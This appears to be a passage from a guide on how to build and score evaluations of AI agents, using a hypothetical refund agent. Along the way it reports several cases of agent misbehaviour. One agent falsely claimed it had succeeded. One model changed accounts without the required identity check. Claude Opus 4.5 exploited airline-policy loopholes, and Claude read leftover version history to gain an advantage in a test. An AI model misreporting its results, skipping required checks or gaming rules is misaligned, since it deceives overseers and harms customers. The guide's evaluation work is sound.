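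Testers can catch some of these faults with a *reference solution*, a known way of completing the task that should pass every grader. A solution that exactly reached METR's stated score would have failed, exposing the mistake. Testers also need to read transcripts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, a keyword search and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

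### Model judges and human reviewers

Testers cannot easily write code that checks whether an agent explained a refusal clearly or gave the right reason for it. For these checks, they give a language model the transcript and a written set of criteria, called a rubric, and ask it whether the agent met them.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 of these judges on their labelled runs. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it passed were failures according to the experts. The judges tended to accept the agent's own account. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, yet the judge described a completed purchase.

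Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models seem to do better, though they were tested on different tasks. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 rubric decisions about agents that operate a computer. Accuracy also depends on the kind of criterion. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, the judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong on 13% to 16% of criteria such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

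A judge can also find faults that never affect the result. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, a human analyst confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic pass/fail check flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, though, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. Because the rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, 113 of these faults were recorded as poor brand voice. The pass/fail check did not use the rubric scores.

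Human graders also disagree and miss defects. A second expert labelled some of the web runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. When two people read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, a team can have people label a sample of runs and compare their verdicts with the judge's. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, three experts each labelled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agents. They did not see the judge's verdicts, but they had the same criteria and the same record of database changes, so any disagreement would come from a difference in judgement.

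The share of runs on which judge and people agree can be misleading. If 90% of runs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and catches no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two readers of the ordering agent's conversations agreed on 72 of 80, so pₒ is 0.90. One reported defects in 19% of conversations and the other in 11%. By chance, both would report a defect in 0.19 × 0.11 ≈ 2% of conversations and neither would in 0.81 × 0.89 ≈ 72%, so pₑ is about 0.74 and kappa is only about 0.61.

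We can hardly expect a model judge to agree with people much more than people agree with each other. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled agents' errors agreed on 86.8% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.47. A model judge's agreement with the same two people was slightly higher, at 88.0% with a kappa of 0.54. The way a study counts ambiguous cases can inflate the measured agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between judge and people, but it counts every case that people called ambiguous as an agreement.

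Kappa does not show how many failures the judge misses. For that, the team needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of real defects it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound runs it passes. With both, the team can also estimate the true rate of defects:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that catches about a fifth of defects and reports them in 10% of runs. The true defect rate is 50% if the judge never raises a false alarm, and 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of sound runs. If the judge reports no defects, the formula cannot recover the true rate, so finding it requires human review.

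These error rates may not hold for a different agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they can depend on the transcripts the judge reads, and recommends auditing a random sample. In the web runs on WebArena, for example, a GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rate of the GPT-4o agent by 8 percentage points and that of the Qwen agent by 19, so the weaker agent scored higher. A shop that switches its refund agent to another model therefore needs to label some new runs.

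Anthropic also recommends judging each criterion separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the transcript does not contain enough information. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the score. Anthropic wrote a new grading prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of document search, and used it to regrade GPT-5's existing transcripts. GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89% because the judge marked fewer correct answers as wrong.

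### A grading specification for the refund agent

In the kettle scenario, suppose the shop's policy also requires the agent to ask for the email address on the order before it pays. The simulated customer knows the address but gives it only when asked.

In run A, the agent reads the policy, asks for the order number and email address, and looks up the order. It mistakenly requests a refund of $84, which the tool rejects because the customer paid $48. The agent then requests $48 and tells the customer that the money is on its way to the card. In run B, the agent asks for the order number but never the email address, looks up the order, reads the policy and refunds $48. It tells the customer that the money will arrive within two days, although that timing appears in neither the policy nor any tool result.

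| Criterion | Grader | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final state:** one refund of $48 on order 4417, to the card used for the purchase, and no other change to the shop's records | Code, on the database | Pass | Pass |
| **Must never happen:** a refund on another order, above the price paid, issued twice (even if reversed later), or issued before the customer gives the email address on the order | Code, on the transcript | Pass | Fail |
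| **Turn limit:** at most ten messages from the agent | Code, on the transcript | Pass | Pass |
| **Judged quality:** tool results support everything the agent says about the refund | Model, answering yes, no or unknown, with a person deciding the unknowns | Pass | Fail |

A trial passes only if it meets all four criteria, so run A passes and run B fails. The rejected request for $84 does not count against run A because no money moved. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) similarly logs forbidden requests that the system rejects but penalises only those that take effect. A grader that checked only the final state would have passed both runs. A grader that required a lookup, a policy check and a single refund call, in that order, would have passed run B and failed run A.

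### Result or route?

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches the testers did not foresee. It says grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. But some rule violations, such as skipping an identity check, do not show in the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can miss a return made without confirmation.

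Cao and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They counted a τ-bench success only if the agent met six further conditions, such as following the policy, describing it correctly and reporting data accurately. GPT-5 judged the transcripts. In the shop tasks, the success rate of GPT-5 as an agent fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi K2 Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%, so Kimi overtook Mistral. GPT-5 might have favoured its own runs, but when Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had rejected, they agreed with 94% to 95% of its rejections for each model.

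*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a perfect reward. But the paper's method treats every breach as equally serious, and many are trivial. Of the 723 breaches found across all of this model's runs, 449 consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids but which doesn't necessarily affect the result. OpenAI's o4-mini never did this and followed the workflow rules much better overall. However, it was the only one of three models that changed accounts without the required identity check. It did so seven times, and a shop would probably worry more about those seven breaches than about the 449.

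Checks on the final state can also reject solutions that the testers did not foresee, as in the airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed on τ²-bench. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy bookings, so the testers expected the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let these passengers change cabin and let passengers in other cabins change flights. It upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. In other runs, it cancelled the booking and made a new one. If an exchange restarted the 30-day limit, the refund agent could similarly exchange a late customer's kettle and then refund the new one.

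Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", but says that such workarounds could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The company's technical report on the model is more critical, describing a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. So whether the run deserves a pass depends on what the airline meant to prevent. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of changing a booking, the model stopped using the loopholes.

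Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, fixing the loopholes and other faults. Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost the same on the original tasks (70.1% and 70.0%), but on the corrected tasks they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic advises against comparing models on the original tasks.

Much of the dispute is about requiring a fixed sequence of actions, but testers can check an agent's route without requiring one. The refund specification, for example, forbids a few harmful actions and otherwise allows any route.

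Code is a good way to check for side effects, because comparing databases finds them reliably and a model judge may not. Lù and colleagues asked model judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported such actions, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

### Partial credit

Under the refund specification, an agent that finds the right order and checks the email address but fails to issue the refund scores the same as one that gives up immediately. The first agent is clearly better, so Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts.

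Credit has to depend on progress, such as finding the order, getting the email address and issuing the refund. If the four criteria were simply averaged, Run B would get 50%, while an agent that apologised and ended the conversation without doing anything would get 75%, because it broke no rule, sent few messages and said nothing false. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) grades agents that operate a computer by their progress. For each step of a run, the grader identifies which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent advanced or completed it.

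Partial credit should not let good work elsewhere make up for a serious breach. Sharma and colleagues use a weighted average of the scores sᵢ, with weights wᵢ, but cap it at the lowest score on any critical criterion:

score = min(lowest critical score, Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

If the list of forbidden actions is a critical criterion, run B scores 0 no matter what else it did well. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping criteria can still penalise one mistake several times. For instance, a wrong order number could fail separate checks on the arguments, the expected steps and the final state. The shop can avoid this by reporting the strict pass rate as its main result and using partial scores only to find where failed runs went wrong.

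## How is an evaluation suite assembled and kept up to date?

The kettle scenario tests the refund agent in one situation. A shop that wants to know whether the agent can handle its refunds needs dozens of scenarios. Most of the work is finding the right cases and making sure that a failed trial is the agent's fault.

### From a complaint to a working task

Anthropic recommends starting with the checks that developers already make by hand before each release. Teams with a product in use can then turn failures from the bug tracker and support queue into tests, starting with those that affect users most. Suppose a customer of the shop ordered a toaster 35 days ago, received it nine days ago, and complains to support that the agent said it was too late for a refund. The testers recreate the order in the test database under an invented name and have the simulated customer make the same request.

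Customers seldom complain about refunds they should not have received, so the complaint queue will contain mostly wrongful refusals. To find wrongful payments, the team has to read production transcripts alongside the refund records.

The next step is to write down what counts as success. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a run. The toaster task fails this standard if the policy reads only "within 30 days", because one expert may count from the order date and the other from the delivery date. The shop then has to correct the policy itself, which also helps the agent in production.

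The testers then write a reference solution, here the tool calls and messages that lead to the right refund, and check that it passes every grader. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by a reviewer of that benchmark, describes running this check on every change to a task, along with a second check to confirm that an agent that does nothing scores zero. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of coding and web tasks, similarly drops coding tasks whose untouched starting files already meet too many of the criteria. The do-nothing check matters a lot for the refund agent because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never replies would pass a grader that looked only at the database. Refusal tasks therefore also need a grader for the message, such as one that checks whether the agent gave the right reason.

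A reference solution shows that someone who knows the answer can pass a task, but not that the instructions are enough for anyone else. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a suite of banking, consulting and legal tasks, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They found minor faults in 10% of those tasks, in the prompt, the rubric or other details, and the team then applied the fixes across the rest of the suite.

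Each trial has to begin from the same clean state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier trials had left behind. Trials that share a machine can also fail together if it runs short of memory, and the team may mistake one fault for several independent failures. The tools in the refund scenarios also need a fixed current date. If they use the real date while the toaster's delivery date stays the same, the valid claim will become late about three weeks after the testers write the task, and the expected answer will be wrong.

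Before adding a task to the suite, the testers run a few agents on it several times and read the transcripts. Anthropic says that when a strong model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. According to Snorkel AI, the usual fix for a task that no agent solves is to make the instructions and tests match, without making the work easier. If the experts still disagree about the right outcome after a revision or two, the team should discard the task.

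Snorkel AI's reviewer checked whether agents could solve the hardest tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 and found that a few were impossible as written, although they had passed every earlier check. In some, the grader required a different result from the one the instructions described. In others, the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution assumed. Running reference solutions in parallel and back to back exposed further failures that a single clean run had missed.

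### Why a few dozen tasks can be enough at first

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams often put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, a change to the agent often has a large effect, so a small suite can detect it. If a new instruction stops the agent from counting the 30 days from the order date, for example, several tasks may go from failing to passing at once, and the team can see the improvement without statistics.

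A small suite is not enough when the remaining faults are rare or the differences between versions are small. If a fault affects 2% of refund requests, a random sample of 30 requests has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98^30) of including at least one that shows the fault. A sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. Choosing tasks from known failures avoids this problem for faults the team has already seen, but not for new ones.

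The choice of tasks also affects the score. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, measured this by drawing samples from its own task pool, on which the success rate was 42.6%. With 50 tasks, the central 90% of samples gave rates between 36% and 48%. With 300 tasks, the range was 41% to 44.3%, though it narrowed partly because the larger samples contained more of the same pool. A suite of 50 tasks can therefore distinguish a good agent from a poor one, but it can't reliably measure an agent's success rate to within a few points.

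### Cases where the agent should hold back

An agent that grants every request will score well on a suite that contains only requests it should grant. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. If the tests had covered only questions that need a search, the team might have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore tested both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model should answer from its own knowledge, such as who founded Apple. Fixing unnecessary searches tended to make the model miss necessary ones, and vice versa, and the team needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to find a balance.

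Tests of business software need the same balance. According to *ShellBench* (2026), AutomationBench places misleading records and policy rules in 600 simulated workflows, so an agent can make a mistake by doing what a record seems to require.

A first suite of 30 tasks for the refund agent might look like this:

| Type of case | Tasks | Should end in a refund | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
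| Ordinary valid claims, such as the cracked kettle | 7 | 7 | They are the bulk of the agent's work, but they resemble one another, so a few cover them |
| Claims the policy excludes, such as late requests or orders already refunded | 6 | 0 | They balance the ordinary claims, and each exclusion needs its own task |
| Claims close to a limit, such as the toaster or a request on day 31 | 4 | 2 | One task on each side of a limit shows whether the agent applies the rule or guesses |
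| Missing or wrong details, such as no order number or somebody else's | 5 | 2 | Simulated customers tend to volunteer these details, so the suite has to withhold them on purpose |
| Awkward amounts, such as gift cards, discounts or two of three items | 3 | 3 | The refund is due, so these isolate errors in the amount |
| Tool faults, such as a timeout after the payment went through | 3 | 2 | They are rare, but a double payment is expensive |
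| Requests for something else, such as a delivery date or a spare lid | 2 | 0 | They show whether the agent starts a refund that nobody wanted |

Sixteen of these tasks should end in a refund and 14 should not. An agent that always gave a refund could pass at most 53% of them, and one that never did could pass at most 47%. If 27 of the 30 tasks called for a refund, the agent that always gave one could score 90%.

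Balancing the suite means that its mix of cases no longer matches the shop's real traffic. Suppose 80% of real requests are ordinary valid claims, and the agent handles all of those but only half of everything else. The agent would handle 90% of real requests correctly but score about 62% on this suite. The shop can still use the suite to find weaknesses and compare versions, but to estimate how many customers the agent serves well, it has to weight each type of case by how often it occurs in real traffic.

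### Four sources of tasks

Most coding benchmarks draw on public repositories. An open-source project already contains bug reports, accepted fixes and often tests for those fixes, but turning them into fair tasks takes work. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), people checked and cleaned the tests for 1,865 problems, most from public projects, and added requirements missing from the descriptions. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, looked for published scientific benchmarks that agents could try to improve on. They kept 10 of 497 candidates from one conference. They then reproduced the published result for each task they used, and two reviewers independently checked each one.

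Repository tasks are also only partly realistic, because a benchmark built from bug reports covers only some of the work that software engineers give coding agents. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions between engineers and coding agents, and studied the third that had at least three user messages. In those sessions, the engineers also asked questions about the code and requested plans, reviews and reorganisation, switching between these within one session.

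The greatest weakness of public material is leakage. Anyone training a model may collect the same pages, including the accepted fixes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which every leading model could reproduce the accepted fix, or details of the problem word for word, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports an earlier audit of SWE-bench which found that, in about a third of successful runs, the bug report or its comments contained the solution or a direct pointer to it.

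Commissioning experts to write new tasks avoids ready-made answers on the web, but it takes a lot of skilled time. The 256 experts behind *APEX-Agents* had 12.9 years of experience on average, and estimated that its 480 tasks would take 1.82 hours each. At that rate, doing every task once would take about 870 hours, excluding the time to invent the scenarios, write the rubrics and review them. The estimates were somewhat high. The 96 tasks that other experts repeated took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70. The tasks' realism also depends on the experts' idea of their own work, which may leave out the vague and badly worded requests that an agent receives in practice.

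Production data can supply real requests for an evaluation suite. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) built a suite called Harvest from developers' sessions with a coding assistant at Meta. It matched each request, in the developer's own words, with the code change that followed, then removed that change from the current code so that an agent could attempt the work again. A language model discarded requests that no test could check. Another filter removed requests that mentioned the finished change by its number, because the agent could have looked up the answer. The pipeline also ran the tests several times without the change, to exclude those that had failed only because of a temporary system fault.

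The process reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. It is automatic, so Meta can repeat it with little effort, but building it took considerable engineering. Harvest is also biased because it includes only requests that led to a change the developer accepted, and so omits those on which the assistant made no progress. A shop that built its suite only from completed refunds would introduce the same bias. Because the code is proprietary, Meta cannot publish the tasks, so outsiders cannot check them. Using public sessions partly solves this problem. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 242 publishable tasks from 61 public repositories.

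Models can also generate the material for tasks, as they did for the bank in τ-Knowledge. Each task costs little to generate, and it is easy to vary one thing at a time. *SkillHorizon*, for example, combines reusable work procedures into longer tasks with different workloads and dependencies. The refund team could have a model turn one complaint into ten versions with different dates, amounts and levels of anger. New tasks cannot already be in a model's training data, but they may be unrealistically tidy, and a mistake in the generator can affect every task. People still have to check a sample of the tasks, and someone has to prove that each answer is correct.

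| Source | Cost | Realism | Risk of leakage | Documented suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | Free material, but much checking and repair | Real problems, narrow range of requests | High, since problems and fixes are public | *SWE-Bench Pro* |
| Private expert authorship | High, often hours of skilled work per task | Good, within what the experts think to include | Low until somebody publishes the tasks | *ExpertCrowd-SWE* |
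| Production data | High to set up, low to repeat | Highest, apart from what the filters remove | Low while the data stays private | Harvest, by Jha and colleagues |
| Generation by models | Low per task, plus review | Varies, with a tendency to be tidy | Low at first, higher after publication | τ-Knowledge |

### Tasks kept in reserve

A suite's owner can limit leakage by keeping some tasks private. *SWE-Bench Pro* has 731 public problems, 276 from start-ups' private code, and 858 held-out problems. The held-out problems resemble the public ones but come from other repositories. If an agent does much better on the public set than on the held-out one, its makers have probably tuned it to the public tasks, or its model has seen them in training. This inference holds only if the two sets are equally hard, so the owner should test this with agents that could not have seen either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*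 keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and checks them for similarity to 93 public datasets.

Developers can also overfit to a private suite. If the refund team rewords its instructions until all 30 tasks pass, some of the gain may come from phrases that fit those 30 customers. The team could set aside another ten tasks and run them only before a release. Each time the team reads their transcripts and changes the agent in response, those tasks become less useful, so it eventually has to replace them. Holding back tasks in a public benchmark also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

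Terminal-Bench, by contrast, publishes its tasks. Agents may use the internet but are told not to look for solutions. The team includes a marker string in the data to ask AI developers to leave it out of training. The team also relies on users to report faults, and removes a task if its solution spreads.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the work of upkeep

Even a carefully checked suite goes out of date. One task in the first Terminal-Bench told agents to download a YouTube video, and Terminal-Bench (2025) explains that the site's changing anti-bot defences could break a solution from one day to the next. By May 2026, six months after the release of version 2.0, the team had found that 28 of that version's 89 tasks needed repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes 12 of these cases to changes in outside software, services or web pages.

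The Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, with 74 new tasks, in July 2026, and version 4.0 in August. Version 4.0 removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. Of the eight removed, two had become too easy, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility faults. The fixes changed instructions, environments and graders. The team also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, after runs with ample resources showed how much agents need, and leading models now rarely run out of time. A shop would need a shorter limit, since a customer will not wait eight hours for a refund.

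A task that every agent passes no longer helps to compare them, but it still costs money to run. When most tasks are like this, real differences look small. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 but 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's own tests used short coding tasks, which did not show the model's gains on longer work.

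The Terminal-Bench team calls a task saturated when all the latest models, including the smaller ones in each family, pass it five times out of five. If eight models each pass a task 98% of the time, the chance that all 40 trials succeed is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the task is more likely to be kept than removed. The rule is strict enough to keep some easy tasks, but it rarely removes one that a model still struggles with. A company with its own suite can move saturated tasks into its regression tests instead of deleting them.

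Outside testers may retire a whole version of a benchmark. Vals AI stopped adding new models to *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). In its final table, from October, the top two agents scored 87.6% and 87.3%.

### What a version number tells users

After each correction, maintainers have to decide which old results still count. Running everything again is expensive. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard, a full run of one model costs between about $100 and $9,600, and the runs for the 22 models with a listed cost total roughly $80,000.

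Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* adopts the three-part version numbers used in software. When the first part changes, users must rerun the agent because the task, its tools or its resources have changed. When the second part changes, they can keep the old runs but must regrade them, because only the grader has changed. When only the third part changes, for example after a correction to the documentation, they can reuse the old scores. The suite has its own version number, and the largest change to any of its tasks determines which part of that number changes. Removing the saturated tasks and changing the resources both required reruns, so the release after 3.0 became 4.0, not 3.1.

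Testers can regrade a run only if they have saved what the grader needs. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the grader in a separate container and stored the agent's files at the end of each trial. For the refund agent, the shop would save the final database and the transcript. Suppose the shop runs each of its 30 tasks five times, then adds a timeout to the refund tool in three tasks and corrects the graders in four others. It needs 15 new runs and 20 regradings, and can reuse the other 115 results.

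The next release followed this scheme. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated graders, and Terminal-Bench's instructions now specify version 4.1.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on version 4.0 with 67.2%, so there is still considerable room for improvement on these tasks.

### A stable series or a current one

Frequent updates keep a suite accurate but make scores from different versions hard to compare. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level on version 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4% respectively. On version 4.0 they scored 44.5% and 37.3%, while Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. The models had not changed, though their settings may have differed between the runs. A graph combining July's and August's scores would show progress that came largely from changes to the tasks and time limits.

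Even a frozen suite goes out of date, because the tools and code it depends on keep changing. At Meta, some of the tools that a coding task depends on expire within 30 to 365 days, and as the code changes, the team can no longer cleanly revert old changes. Jha and colleagues therefore rebuild Harvest periodically. This gives them tasks too recent to be in the models' training data, but they have to rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

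Repairing a benchmark changes agents' scores more than their rankings. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the repaired version, 2.1, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, though some agents moved by up to three places. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. The researchers recommend numbered releases with fixed contents and a public record of changes, so that a score always refers to a known set of tasks.

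For its own agent, the shop could keep 20 of the 30 tasks unchanged for a year, apart from corrections, and replace the other ten each quarter with recent failures. The fixed tasks would show whether the agent was getting better or worse, and the new ones would show whether it could handle customers' current requests. When the shop has to change the fixed tasks, it can run the current agent on both versions to see how much of the next change in score comes from the tasks.

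## How many runs does a score need, and what does an average hide?

The refund agent may pass the kettle scenario once and fail it the next time, so testers repeat each task and average the results. But two agents that both average 75% can be very different to rely on. One may always handle three out of four kinds of request and always fail the fourth, while the other fails a quarter of the time on every kind.

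### Two measures of repeated success

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average both over the tasks in a suite. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a program can test several attempts and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right for one customer after another.

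To estimate either measure, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then consider every possible group of k trials out of the n. There are C(n,k) such groups, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these groups, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. For one task, the estimates are therefore:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

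Each group is a set of k independent attempts, so the share of groups with only successes equals, on average, the true chance of k successes in a row. This makes the estimates unbiased, but they require at least k trials per task.

Suppose the shop runs two tasks eight times each. The agent passes the kettle task all eight times and a gift-card task four times. Eight trials form 70 groups of four. For the gift-card task, one of these groups contains only successes and one contains only failures. Averaged over the two tasks, the results are:

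pass^1 = (8/8 + 4/8) / 2 = 75%

pass^4 = (70/70 + 1/70) / 2 ≈ 51%

pass@4 = (70/70 + 69/70) / 2 ≈ 99%

Raising the average to the fourth power gives the right answer only if the agent has the same chance of passing every task. Here it gives 0.75^4, or 32%, which is well below the 51% found by counting. The kettle task accounts for nearly all of that 51%, because a task that the agent always passes counts in full however large k is. When tasks differ in difficulty, the shortcut gives a figure that is too low, sometimes by a lot. In τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o had an average of about 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%, whereas 0.61^8 is about 2%.

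### Twenty trials of every task

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times each on the 507 business tasks in ThinkingBox, or 10,140 trials per model. For four of the models, the table shows how many tasks each one passed every time, sometimes or never.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 trials | Tasks passed in some trials | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
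| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have average scores about one point apart, but Opus 5 had almost twice as many tasks that it passed in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra had the fifth-highest average of the 18 models, yet came second on tasks passed in all 20 trials. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% in all 20 trials. A shop could identify the requests GPT-6 Astra always fails and send them to a person. This would not help much with Kimi-K3, because it passes most tasks in some trials and fails them in others.

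(The pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues report are mostly a little higher than these counts imply. They calculate (c/n)^k for each task, which is biased upwards, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so says little about weak models on hard tasks.)

The average also hides differences between kinds of work. Opus 5 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 overall but only 50% on hotel bookings, against 68% for GPT-5.4, so a hotel that chose between them by overall score would get the agent that scored lower on bookings.

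An agent can fail one of its 20 trials through no fault of its own. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, and if such errors spoiled just 1% of trials, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 only 82% of the time. The simulated customer also varies between trials and sometimes makes things up. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 customer replies as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The score can also miss mistakes, because 477 of the tasks are graded on the database alone. An agent that made the right change but described it wrongly would still pass.

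### Why the same agent gets different scores

A leaderboard usually reports one run of the whole suite. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score depends on luck. They ran three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, ten times on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 runs of individual tasks. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At zero, it always takes the one it rates most likely.)

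Across the 12 configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same scaffold and settings. A gain of two or three points based on one run of each agent may therefore be noise.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the configurations. Qwen3-32B's scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The same input can still produce different outputs at temperature zero, although in theory it should not. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

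A single different token can send two runs down different paths, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. In one Django task at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug. Most runs diverged in the first 1% of their length, so small differences had plenty of time to grow. In customer-service tests, the simulated customer adds more variation.

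*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tool-calling tasks and found an average similarity of 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments. The agents followed much the same procedure but varied the search queries, date formats and wording of messages. For a refund agent, a change in an argument can matter more than a change in the order of calls, because the arguments include the refund amount.

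Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance. If the shop's agent will run at a temperature of 1, the shop should test it at 1 and repeat the trials.

The three models in this experiment are well behind today's best, but newer models' results also vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models. The share of tasks whose result changed ranged from 18% with GPT-Sol to 46% with Sonnet. The average hardly changed, because tasks previously recorded as passes did worse when repeated, tasks recorded as failures did better, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In five repeats of a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed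 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

### Putting an interval on a score

Suppose the shop runs each of its 30 tasks five times and the agent passes 120 of the 150 trials, or 80%. It passes 21 tasks all five times, three tasks three times, three tasks twice, and three tasks never. How far might the 80% be from the agent's true success rate on refunds of this kind?

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. If the 150 trials were independent, it would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150), or 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the result would be 80% ± 6.4 points.

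This interval is too narrow. Trials of one task share the same order, the same policy clause and the same graders, so they tend to pass or fail together. The three tasks that the agent never passed produced 15 failed trials, but they show only three kinds of request that it cannot handle. The shop should calculate one pass rate per task and treat the 30 rates as its data:

SE = s / √T

Here T is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of their pass rates. In the example, s is 0.34, so the standard error is 6.2 points and the interval is 80% ± 12.2 points, almost twice as wide.

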